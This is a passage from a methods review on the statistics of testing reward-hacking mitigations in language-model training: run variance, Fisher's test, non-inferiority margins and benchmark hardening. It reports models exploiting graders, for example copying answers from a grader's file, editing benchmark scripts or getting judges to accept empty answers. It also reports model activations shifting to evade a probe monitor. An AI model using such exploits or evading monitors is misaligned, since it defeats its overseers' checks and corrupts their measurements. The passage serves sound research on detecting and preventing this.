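If a mitigation lowers capability, researchers can usually match the mitigated model to a checkpoint from earlier in the unmitigated model's training, when its capability was also lower. For example, ordinary KL regularisation left Zhao and colleagues' models within 3 points of the untrained model's accuracy. An early unmitigated checkpoint with similar accuracy would probably also have almost never hacked, so the difference in hacking at matched accuracy would be close to zero.

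Matching is harder when the mitigated model is more capable than the unmitigated model ever becomes. Suppose an unmitigated model never gets above 18% because it starts hacking, and ends at 15% with a hack rate of 79%. A mitigated model ends at 24% with a hack rate of 5%, and no unmitigated version reaches 24% to compare it with. A regression would still give an estimate, but only by extrapolating beyond the unmitigated model's data. *A First Course in Causal Inference* therefore lists overlap as an explicit assumption, which here means that runs with and without the mitigation must both have some chance of reaching the capability level being compared.

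Researchers can report that the mitigated model dominates the final unmitigated one. It is more capable than all of the earliest unmitigated versions but doesn't dominate them, because they hadn't yet found the exploit and hacked less than 5% of the time.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the reward that a chat model has learned to pursue, identify the parts associated with hacking, and train the model further to correct it. In one experiment, ordinary training gave a true reward of 3.52 and a proxy reward 1.86 higher. Their adversarial method, which penalises the parts associated with hacking, raised the true reward to 4.38 and reduced the gap to 0.41. All four of their methods beat all six alternatives on both measures, so the comparison doesn't require matched capability.

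That dominance is less decisive than it looks. Beigi and colleagues list each alternative at only one setting, so a better-tuned version might do better. The two measures also overlap, because the gap is the proxy reward minus the true reward, so a higher true reward shrinks it. The higher true reward accounts for 0.86 points of the 1.45-point reduction in the gap, and a lower proxy reward accounts for the other 0.59. A separate count of hacks would show more clearly how much the model's behaviour changed.

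## Drawing conclusions from a few training runs

Training runs that use the same method can produce very different results, so researchers need to train several models to judge it. They rarely train many, because training is expensive.

### Variation within a run and between runs

Chance affects the results during both testing and training. A trained model samples its answers, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating the training also produces a different model. The random seed typically controls the order of the problems and the sampling of attempts during training. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to locate items on a computer screen, the seed also determines which 8,000 prompts the model trains on.

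Suppose researchers train $R$ models and test each one on $n$ attempts. The standard error of the average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{attempt}}^2}{R\,n}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{attempt}}$ the standard deviation between attempts by one model. Extra attempts shrink only the second term.

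The LeetCode test has 113 problems with ten attempts each, or 1,130 attempts per model. The table below assumes a solve rate of 20% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs.

| Runs | Attempts per run | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,130 | 3,390 | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 11,300 | 33,900 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 339 | 3,390 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1,130 | 11,300 | 0.7 points |

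Ten times as many attempts hardly help, while spreading the original 3,390 attempts over ten runs cuts the error by about 30%. (The calculation treats attempts as independent. In practice, attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the test is less precise than it looks.)

The unit of analysis for a conclusion about a method is the training run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) states this as a rule and treats checkpoints saved during one run as repeated measurements of that run.

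In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers had been comparing training recipes on the assumption that repeating a recipe would give the same score. When they changed only the seed, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. They concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their experiments to detect.

### What the LeetCode tests compared

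*Steering RL Training* compared each mitigation with the clean baseline using a paired t-test at the 0.01 level. For each method, the team averaged 30 scores per test problem, ten from each of three training runs. The test compared these averages across problems, so its sample size was 113 even though each method had only three runs. A small p-value is therefore good evidence that these three mitigated models would also differ from these three baseline models on other LeetCode problems, but much weaker evidence that three new runs would show the same difference.

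Suppose one of three mitigated runs hacks on 45% of attempts, while the other two and all three clean baseline runs never hack. The average hack rate for the mitigated runs is 15%. A paired test across problems would give a t statistic of roughly 10 to 30, depending on how much the hacking concentrates on particular problems, and a p-value far below 0.001. But a test that counts how many runs hacked gives a p-value of 1. The difference between these trained models is real, but three runs are too few to tell how often training with the mitigation would produce a model that hacks.

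*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) provides a real example, though it measures accuracy rather than hacking. It compares ordinary GRPO with a variant for models that process images, using two seeds. The variant scored 1.0 point higher on one seed and 0.7 points higher on the other. Pooling 21,342 answers to individual questions gives a p-value of 0.00027, but a t-test on the two differences gives 0.11. The paper warns that its single-run tests compare specific trained models, and that two seeds give only a rough estimate of how much results vary.

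The LeetCode team seems to have used one data point per run when it compared screening with penalties at equal monitor accuracy. A run is the right unit for a claim about methods. The p-value was 0.03, above the 0.01 threshold used in the other tests.

### Runs that either hack or don't

After ordinary training, repeated runs often reach similar scores. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% across six mathematics benchmarks, although their scores on one small benchmark ranged from 24.2% to 26.5%. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 0.5 points or less for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models. The three *WinDOM* runs differed by less than a point on each test.

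Hack rates can vary far more between runs, because each rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely. A run that finds the exploit early enough may end up using it constantly, while another never starts hacking.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) observed this in a different setting. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. Some judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". The starting model almost never produced these answers, so the researchers first added some to its fine-tuning data. On hard problems, an exploit then took hold in 12 of 21 runs. Each of these exploits had earned reward between 234 and 804 times before taking hold, and it usually crowded out the others.

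The mean may describe none of these runs, and adding a standard error or standard deviation doesn't help. Suppose seven of ten runs never hack and three end at 50%, so the mean is 15%:

- The mean plus or minus one standard error covers 7% to 23%, a range that contains no runs.
- The mean plus or minus one standard deviation covers −9% to 39%. This includes impossible values and leaves out all three runs that hacked.

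Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in simulated robot control. They trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks. Only about 32% of the score distributions were consistent with a bell curve, and many of the others were lopsided or had two peaks. On one task, 30% of runs failed, and all of these fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood also point out that standard errors and confidence intervals don't measure spread. They describe uncertainty about an average, so they shrink towards zero as researchers add runs, even if the runs remain just as variable.

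They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile and highlighting the individual training curves at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. With ten runs or fewer, researchers can plot every run. Researchers measuring hacking should also report how many runs showed hacking, as Wong and colleagues do.

The share of runs that hacked depends on a threshold, so researchers should check whether other reasonable thresholds change the result. Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit as established when its rate rose by at least 5 points at two consecutive evaluations. They found nine cases in their 24 main runs with four of the judges. Looser and stricter definitions gave between nine and twelve cases, and their main result held under all of them.

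A simple count is less useful when hacking develops gradually or every run hacks to a similar degree. In the biography environment, the ten unmonitored runs had an average detail score of 0.96 with a standard error of 0.01, so they must have been very similar. Wong and colleagues report average hack rates for that environment and the medical one. A plot of every run works in both situations.

### What a few runs can rule out

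If the true share of runs that hack is $\pi$, the chance that none of $n$ independent runs hacks is $(1-\pi)^n$. The largest share that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

$$\pi_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. The table lists it for several numbers of runs, along with the compute required, based on the 8 to 12 hours per run that Wong and colleagues report on an H200 (a high-end GPU).

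| Runs, none of which hacked | Upper bound on the true share | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 24–36 |
| 5 | 45% | 40–60 |
| 10 | 26% | 80–120 |
| 20 | 14% | 160–240 |
| 29 | 10% | 232–348 |
| 59 | 5% | 472–708 |

Three clean runs are therefore compatible with a method that fails more often than it works. Screening with the exact monitor may have looked more reliable than it was for this reason. Its three runs in the 2025 experiment averaged 0.9% hacking, but when Wong and colleagues later ran it with ten seeds, four developed hacking. If the true share of runs that develop hacking were 40%, three runs would all avoid it about 22% of the time. The later runs also lasted 400 steps instead of 200, which may explain part of the difference. Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty, since the exact 95% interval for four out of ten is 12% to 74%.

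Researchers can compare two methods with Fisher's exact test. Suppose all three unmitigated runs hack and none of the three mitigated runs does. If the mitigation made no difference, the three runs that hacked could have been any three of the six, and there are 20 ways to choose them. Two of these put all the hacking in one group, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is the smallest possible with three runs per method.

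| Unmitigated runs that hacked | Mitigated runs that hacked | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.09 |
| 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.03 |
| 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.01 |

The third row matches the result for easier training problems, where hacking developed in six of ten unmonitored runs instead of all ten. The count alone is only weak evidence that easier problems reduce hacking, but Wong and colleagues also found that hacking started significantly later on them (p < 0.001) and was less common on them when a monitor was in use. The step at which hacking begins is more informative than whether it begins at all, provided the analysis includes the runs in which it never began, for example by recording that they went at least 400 steps without hacking.

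Extra unmitigated runs are useful because every mitigation can be compared against the same ones. If 20 of 20 unmitigated runs hack and none of three mitigated runs does, the p-value falls to about 0.0006, which is strong evidence that the mitigation has some effect. The mitigation may still be unreliable, because the upper bound on the hacking rate for mitigated runs remains 63%.

Capability scores vary more smoothly, so an ordinary t interval is usually reasonable. With three runs, the 95% interval extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, and with ten runs it extends 0.7. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the interval is ±5.0 points with three runs and ±1.4 with ten. Three runs would therefore be too few to support most claims that a mitigation does not reduce capability.

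### Evidence from game-playing agents

The most thorough study of this problem, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), predates most work on language models. It examined Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent learns each of 26 video games from the equivalent of two to three hours of play. Most published results came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game and scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1.

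They then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied widely between samples. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in published results was probably better. The median was also biased. For the algorithm SPR, using five runs instead of 100 raised the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead over one competitor.

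Agarwal and colleagues estimate that reliable comparisons of medians on this benchmark need 50 to 100 runs. As a check, they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised artificially. They needed about 25 runs per algorithm to detect a 25% improvement and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. When they left the copy's scores unchanged, differences of up to 20% could still appear with 100 runs.

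Papers also differed in whether they reported the best score reached during training or the score at the end. On this benchmark, that choice made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. A mitigation study would have the same problem if it reported the best checkpoint for one method and the last checkpoint for another.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend three tools for studies with 3 to 10 runs per task. Each needs some care when the outcome is hacking.

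**Stratified bootstrap intervals.** Researchers resample each game's runs with replacement, recompute the overall score, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. In tests with 200 runs of one algorithm, these intervals were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The method works with so few runs partly because it combines 26 games, whereas a hacking study often has a single environment. If none of three runs hacked, every resample will also contain no hacking, so the bootstrap interval will be 0% to 0%, even though the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability that a run hacks is 63%.

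The **interquartile mean** drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme scores, and it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. But in a study of hacking, the extreme runs may matter most. Suppose nine of twelve runs end at a 1% hack rate and three end at 50%. The mean is about 13%, but the interquartile mean is 1%, because it drops all three runs with the 50% rate.

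**Performance profiles.** These show the share of runs that score above each possible value. For hack rates $h_1, \dots, h_R$, the profile is

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}[h_i > \tau],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example with twelve runs, the curve stays at 25% for every $\tau$ from 1% up to 50%. It shows how many runs hacked and how badly, without a fixed threshold. This makes it the most useful of the three for hacking.

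Agarwal and colleagues advise using intervals and effect sizes rather than relying on significance tests, because readers often take a non-significant result as proof of no effect. This is good advice for hacking studies too, where an exact interval such as "0% to 63%" makes it obvious how little we can conclude from three runs.

### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can reduce the effect of chance by using the same seeds for both methods and comparing the results seed by seed. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called VEPO on mathematics problems in this way. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO scored 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points higher on three seeds. A paired t interval for the average advantage runs from about 1.8 to 2.6 points. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would widen the interval to about 1.0 to 3.4 points.

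Pairing worked well there because a seed that was good for one method was also good for the other. This may not be true of hacking, because a mitigation changes the updates from the first steps, so two runs that start with the same problems in the same order soon produce different attempts.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the pairs where exactly one run hacked. Lyu and colleagues used it to compare hard and easy problems across 12 pairs of runs. In seven pairs an exploit took hold only on the hard problems, and in no pair did one take hold only on the easy problems, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016. The test needs at least six differing pairs, all in the same direction, to reach 0.05, so three paired runs are never enough. Pairing would not make the comparison of ten runs with six significant either, because four differing pairs give p = 0.125.

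Some of the runs in Lyu and colleagues' study also shared a starting point. Their main question was whether they could predict which exploit a model would learn first. They multiplied how often the starting model produced each exploit by how often the judge accepted it. When they counted runs, this product predicted better than the judge's acceptance rate alone by 10 to 0 (p = 0.002), and better than the model's production rate alone by 12 to 0 (p = 0.0005). But many of these runs began from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so they weren't fully independent. When the researchers counted checkpoints instead, the results were in the same direction but the evidence was weaker, at 7 to 0 (p = 0.016) and 5 to 0 (p = 0.063).

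Whether a few seeds are enough can depend on the measure. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a modified version on competition mathematics, using three seeds. The modified version's single-attempt accuracy was 0.1 points lower than GRPO's on one seed, 1.0 higher on another and 0.5 lower on the third. The main experiment used the seed with the 1.0-point gain. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was higher for the modified version on every seed, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. *QLPO* (2026) also uses three seeds, to test a method for shortening answers. The method's gains in accuracy were no larger than the variation between runs, but it shortened answers by 27% for one model and 49% for another.

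Seeds used to develop a mitigation shouldn't also be used to test it. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from the first three unmonitored runs, then used it as a monitor with the same three seeds and with seven new ones. The model's internal activations did not shift to evade the probe on the original seeds, but they shifted substantially on the new ones, lowering the probe's score by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing only on the original seeds would have suggested that training doesn't teach the model to evade this probe.

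### Comparing many mitigations

With $m$ independent tests at significance level $\alpha$, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-(1-\alpha)^m$. The LeetCode team tested five monitors with two methods each and measured both hacking and capability, which makes 20 comparisons with the clean baseline, not counting inoculation prompts. If the tests were independent, this chance would be 64% at the 0.05 level and 18% at the stricter 0.01 level the team used.

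The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, $m$. Holm's method controls the same error but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next by $m-1$, and so on, and raises any corrected value that falls below the previous one to match it. Lyu and colleagues applied Holm's method to their five main tests. The p-value of 0.016 for hard and easy problems was the fourth smallest, so it doubled to 0.031.

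Correcting for multiple comparisons can make it impossible for a small study to find a significant result. With five runs per method, the smallest possible two-sided p-value in Fisher's test is 0.008. If researchers test ten mitigations, Bonferroni's correction raises this to 0.08, so even a perfect result isn't significant at the 0.05 level. It is better to choose one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

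Correcting for multiple tests also doesn't fix the wrong unit of analysis. Wong and colleagues tested whether features of an answer, such as explanatory text after the code, were associated with a judge's accuracy at recognising hacks. Of 70 correlations, 37 had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about 3.5. All 37 remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, and 26 remained significant after the Bonferroni correction. But these calculations assume that the answers are independent, and many came from the same run. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the p-values as approximate.

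Comparisons that share a baseline are not independent, because chance variation in the baseline runs affects all of them. In the 2025 LeetCode experiment, both penalties and screening with the exact monitor beat the clean baseline on capability, but both results depend on the same three baseline runs. If those runs happened to be poor, both mitigations would look better than they are. When researchers compare $k$ mitigations with one baseline, a standard rule is to give the baseline about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many runs as each mitigation, or about three times as many for ten mitigations.

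### Choosing the number of runs

To detect a difference of $\Delta$ between two methods, researchers need roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies this formula to its own runs, which had a standard deviation of about 5 points. A 5-point gain needs 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99.

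These numbers depend heavily on $\sigma$. With a standard deviation of 1 point, as in some of the coding runs above, the formula gives only four runs for a 2-point difference, plus a few more to allow for the small sample. It is therefore worth doing a pilot with repeated baseline runs to estimate $\sigma$.

The formula doesn't suit all-or-nothing hacking. Suppose every unmitigated run hacks and a mitigation reduces the true share of runs that hack to 60%. Fisher's test would detect this about 37% of the time with ten runs per method and about 95% of the time with 20.

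Few studies train that many models. In *AdaStop*, Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) looked at the 18 papers at a major 2022 machine-learning conference that used a popular set of simulated robot tasks. Eleven papers used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten. The main reason is the compute required. At the rate they report, the 670 runs by Wong and colleagues took between 5,400 and 8,000 GPU-hours. Agarwal and colleagues note that five runs on each of the 50 or more games in the full Atari benchmark take over 1,000 GPU-days.

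Researchers can save runs by deciding how many to train as the results come in. They can't repeat an ordinary test after each batch and stop when it becomes significant, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. Testing five times at evenly spaced points, each at the 0.05 level, raises the overall false positive rate to about 14%. AdaStop corrects for this with stricter thresholds. In the paper's example, each algorithm starts with five runs. The method then shuffles the algorithm labels on the scores to see how often chance alone would give a difference as large as the observed one. If the result is unclear, each algorithm gets five more runs, up to a fixed maximum. The procedure can compare several algorithms at once and limits the chance of any false positive among the comparisons.

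In one demonstration with a maximum of 30 runs, five runs per algorithm were enough to separate two algorithms on one task. On another task, ten runs were enough to separate the first algorithm from two others, but 30 were not enough to separate it from a third. AdaStop doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, so it suits hack rates. Its main limitation is that, with small samples, its guarantee covers only whether two distributions of scores differ in any way, not whether their averages differ. It also handles only one task at a time.

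Researchers testing mitigations could probably save the most training runs by dropping failed methods early. If hacking breaks out in all three of a method's first runs, they can be 95% confident that it would break out in at least 37% of all runs with that method, and few developers would want to use it. They could then use the remaining runs to test the methods that passed. They should set this rule in advance and use new runs of those methods for the final comparison.

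## Showing that capability was preserved

Papers on mitigations often conclude that capability was preserved because they found no statistically significant drop. This is weak evidence, since a real drop will usually not be significant in a small experiment.

### Why a non-significant drop proves little

Suppose a mitigation lowers the true solve rate by 2 percentage points, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs per method, a t-test at the 0.05 level detects the loss only about 16% of the time. The chance rises to 56% with 10 runs and 87% with 20. Researchers are therefore more likely to find "no significant drop" if they train fewer models, so accepting that result as evidence of preserved capability creates the wrong incentive.

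*Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in a project that repeated published cancer biology experiments. The project counted a null result as replicated if neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect, and 11 of 15 results met this standard. Pawel and colleagues instead checked whether both studies had ruled out every effect above a generous threshold. This was true for only 4 of the 15 results, and the rest were inconclusive.

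Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers mistakenly treat a non-significant result as no effect. *From Rebound to Remedy* uses similar reasoning to conclude that its mitigations left coding ability intact. The conclusion may well be right, but readers also need to know how large a loss the results rule out.

### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a safer or cheaper new drug works nearly as well as an existing one. They use a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the new drug is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise, so an experiment that is too small fails the test.

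Let $C_1$ be the capability of models trained with the mitigation, $C_0$ that of the clean baseline, and $M$ the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss that still counts as unimportant. In the form used by the US drug regulator, in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the hypotheses are

$$H_0: C_0 - C_1 \ge M, \qquad H_1: C_0 - C_1 < M.$$

The test has four steps:

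1. Choose the baseline, the capability test and $M$ before training the models.
2. Train several models with each method, and give each run one score on the loophole-closed test.
3. Compute the average difference $D = C_1 - C_0$ and its 95% confidence interval. With $n$ runs per method and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the interval is $D \pm t\,s\sqrt{2/n}$, where $t$ comes from the t distribution with $2n-2$ degrees of freedom.
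4. Claim that capability was preserved only if the whole interval lies above $-M$.

In the invented example below, the clean baseline solves 24% of problems and the mitigated models solve 23.5%. The standard deviation and the margin are both 2 points.

| Runs per method | Difference | p-value for a difference | 95% interval | Preserved within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.77 | −5.0 to +4.0 | Not shown |
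| 10 | −0.5 | 0.58 | −2.4 to +1.4 | Not shown |
| 20 | −0.5 | 0.43 | −1.8 to +0.8 | Yes |

None of the three experiments found a significant drop in capability. The smallest has the highest, and so most reassuring, p-value, but its three runs can't rule out a loss of almost 5 percentage points. If the model started at 12%, that loss would be 40% of what it learned.

A mitigation can also pass this test while causing a statistically significant loss of capability. An interval from −1.5 to −0.3 shows a real loss that is smaller than the margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar result for ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct changed scores on safety benchmarks significantly (p = 0.017), but by less than the paper's margin of 2 points. Papers should report both that the change is significant and that it is within the margin.

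Researchers should also state the confidence level. Drug regulators typically use a 95% interval, which allows at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority. Many papers outside medicine use a 90% interval, which raises this limit to 5% and makes the test easier to pass.

To find how many runs give an 80% chance of passing, researchers can use the earlier formula for detecting a difference $\Delta$, with $M$ minus the true loss in place of $\Delta$. If the margin and the standard deviation between runs are both 2 points, a mitigation with no true loss needs about 16 runs per method. One with a true loss of 1 point needs about 63, even though that loss is within the margin.

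### Choosing the margin

A margin in percentage points means little unless we know how much training improved performance. Suppose the starting model solves 12% of problems and the clean baseline solves 14%. A mitigation that prevented all learning would still fall within a 2-point margin.

Medical researchers avoid this by setting the margin relative to the existing drug's benefit. The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. The FDA wanted reteplase to keep at least half of streptokinase's benefit, so it set the margin at half of 2.1, or 1.05 points.

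For a mitigation, the starting model takes the place of the placebo and the clean baseline that of the existing drug. Researchers can decide in advance what share $f$ of the gain from training the mitigated model must keep. If $C_s$ is the starting model's capability, they then test whether

$$K = C_1 - \left[C_s + f\,(C_0 - C_s)\right]$$

is above zero. This avoids having to know the gain before the experiment. Its interval is $K \pm t\,s\sqrt{(1+f^2)/n}$, if the starting model's score is precise enough to ignore its error.

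With $f = 0.8$ and the 20 runs per method from the example above, the mitigated models must score more than 21.6%. They exceed this by $K = 1.9$ points, with an interval of about 0.7 to 3.1, so the mitigation passes. If the clean baseline had reached only 14% and the mitigated models 13.5%, the loss would still be half a point, but it would be a quarter of the gain. $K$ would then be −0.1, with an interval of −1.3 to 1.1, so the mitigation would fail.

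The convention in medicine is to preserve at least half of the effect, although *Interpretation of active-control randomised trials* notes arguments for a higher share. Half seems too lenient for most mitigations, since few developers would accept losing half of the capability gained from training.

A threshold based only on the starting model is weaker still. Wong and colleagues classify a run as degenerate if its accuracy falls below about 6%, half the starting model's accuracy. This is a sensible way to detect collapse, but a model that learned nothing would still score well above the threshold.

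Requiring a mitigation to keep a set share of the gain can also be too lenient. If training raises the solve rate from 12% to 72%, keeping 80% of the gain allows a loss of 12 percentage points. The European drug regulator, EMA, makes the same objection in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) and asks what the lost share would mean for patients. Researchers could therefore also limit the loss in percentage points and require the mitigation to meet both criteria.

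The margin for an acceptable loss of capability should depend on how serious the consequences of that loss would be. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses 2 points, which it treats as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model, and also reports results for 1, 3 and 5 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also uses 2 points, partly because its comparisons couldn't resolve smaller differences, but recommends a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. The European Medicines Agency advises against choosing a margin just because the experiment can meet it. If an experiment is too small to test a meaningful margin, researchers should say so.

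It is less clear whether a large reduction in hacking justifies a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug has shown some other important advantage, such as better safety. The EMA's draft rejects wider margins based on advantages that researchers only expect when they plan a trial. The EMA's approach seems better for mitigations, because developers differ in how much they value less hacking and can make the trade-off themselves once they know the results for both hacking and capability.

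Small losses can also accumulate. If researchers add five mitigations one at a time and compare each new model only with the previous one, each could stay within a 2-point margin while the total loss approaches 10 points. They should compare the final model with the original clean baseline.

If researchers didn't set a margin in advance, they can still report the largest capability loss that the data don't rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" to distinguish them from tests against a margin chosen beforehand.

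### Testing less hacking and preserved capability together

A paper that proposes a mitigation needs to show two things:

- **Less hacking:** with the loophole open, mitigated models hack less than the unmitigated baseline.
- **Preserved capability:** with the loophole closed, their capability is not below the clean baseline's by more than the margin.

The hacking test is an ordinary test for a difference, and the capability test is a non-inferiority test. The stricter prompt in *Countdown-Code*, for example, would pass the hacking test but fail any reasonable capability test.

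Researchers don't need to correct for multiple testing if they require a mitigation to pass both the capability test and the hacking test. If the mitigation reduces capability by more than the margin, it will pass the capability test at most 2.5% of the time, and requiring it to pass the hacking test as well can't raise the chance of a false claim. The same reasoning applies if the mitigation doesn't reduce hacking. Researchers would need a correction if they tested several mitigations and reported whichever one passed.

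Requiring a mitigation to pass both tests means that good mitigations fail more often. If a good mitigation has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes both only 64% of the time. Adding capability tests lowers that chance further. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of preference training, requires accuracy on every task to stay within 5 points of its starting value. This is strict, but an average over tasks could hide a large loss on one of them.

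The capability test also needs evidence that the experiment could have detected a loss. Careless work tends to hide real effects, so in a non-inferiority test it can make a mitigation that reduces capability appear to preserve it. For example, if a poor learning rate keeps the clean baseline from learning anything, almost any mitigation will match it. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the clean baseline clearly beats the starting model.

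A few runs can be enough when the effects are large. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking, with three seeds per condition. Replacing some of those examples with honest answers gave a hacking score 22.2 points lower than deleting a quarter of them (p = 0.014). Answer quality passed a non-inferiority test, with an estimated change of +14.7 points and an interval of +7.5 to +21.9. Since the whole interval is above zero, the result would pass with any margin. However, the replacement only roughly halved hacking.

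### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports both measures for a mitigation that changes only the environment. The benchmark tests 13 commercial and open models on practical tasks in a sandbox, where they can run commands and edit files. The four families of tasks are building a data pipeline, investigating logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a damaged dataset. Each has six steps, which models attempt separately or in chains.

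A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct result to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Separate rules search the activity log for exploits, such as editing a benchmark script or reading a file that contains the answers. An attempt can count as both a success and an exploit.

Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways. The hardened version removed files that the task didn't require, varied file names or added a random code that had to carry through each step, checked that models had actually completed each step, and protected the grading files. Individually, these changes lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. Together they had a much larger effect:

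| Environment | Exploit rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Hardened | 0.8% | 82.8% |

Hardening reduced exploits by 5.7 points (95% interval 4.8 to 6.6), which easily passes the hacking test. Thaman also reports a non-significant drop of 0.4 points in success (p > 0.5) and concludes that hardening worked "without degrading task success".

The design makes it possible to estimate how large a drop the data rule out. Each model attempted 40 task instances of six steps each, plus 35 chains, which gives 275 graded attempts. If all 13 models did this in both environments, each success rate is based on 3,575 attempts. This number also reproduces the published interval for exploits, so it is probably about right. The standard error of the difference in success is then

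$$\sqrt{\frac{0.832 \times 0.168 + 0.828 \times 0.172}{3{,}575}} \approx 0.0089,$$

or 0.89 points, and the 95% interval runs from −2.1 to +1.3.

The results therefore support a margin of 2.5 points but not 2 points. With a 90% interval, the lower end would be −1.9 and the results would support a 2-point margin, so researchers should fix the confidence level in advance too. Thaman didn't test against a margin, so the fairest summary is that hardening probably lowered success by no more than about 2 points.

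This calculation treats all attempts as independent, although many share a model and a task. If correlation between those attempts doubled the variance, the interval would widen to about −2.9 to +2.1. Comparing the same models on the same tasks in both environments could instead narrow the interval. Models may also differ in ways the average doesn't show. With 275 attempts per environment, the interval for any one model would extend about 6 points either side of its estimate.

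The success rate in the original environment also includes some attempts that used exploits. In one case, OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a file left by the grader, and the attempt was counted as correct. If every attempt that used an exploit was counted as correct, honest successes made up only 76.7% of attempts in the original environment, compared with at least 82.0% in the hardened one. If none were, the honest success rate fell by between 0.4 and 1.2 points after hardening. Hardening may therefore have increased the honest success rate, and reporting how many exploiting attempts succeeded would show whether it did.

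Thaman tested finished models without training them, so a drop in success would have meant that the hardened environment obstructed honest work, for instance by hiding a file the task required. The small difference in success is good evidence that the environment mostly didn't do this, but it doesn't show how much a model would learn if trained there.

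## What published mitigations achieve on both measures

Hardening changes the environment but not the training method. Four recent papers test mitigations that intervene in training or in the model: monitors, removable parameters, penalties based on a model's activations, and steering. All four measure hacking with the loophole open and capability with it closed. None sets a non-inferiority margin, so readers have to judge from the averages how much each method reduces capability.

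### Monitors in the coding environment

Wong and colleagues ran the largest study, with ten seeds per method in three environments. In the coding environment, the model learned to hack in all ten unmonitored runs. The team first tried penalties based on two simple monitors. One was a probe they had trained on examples of deception unrelated to LeetCode. The other was a Qwen3 235B judge whose prompt described the grading but not the loophole.

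The models still hacked in most runs, and they ended up about as capable as before training, slightly less with the probe and slightly more with the judge.

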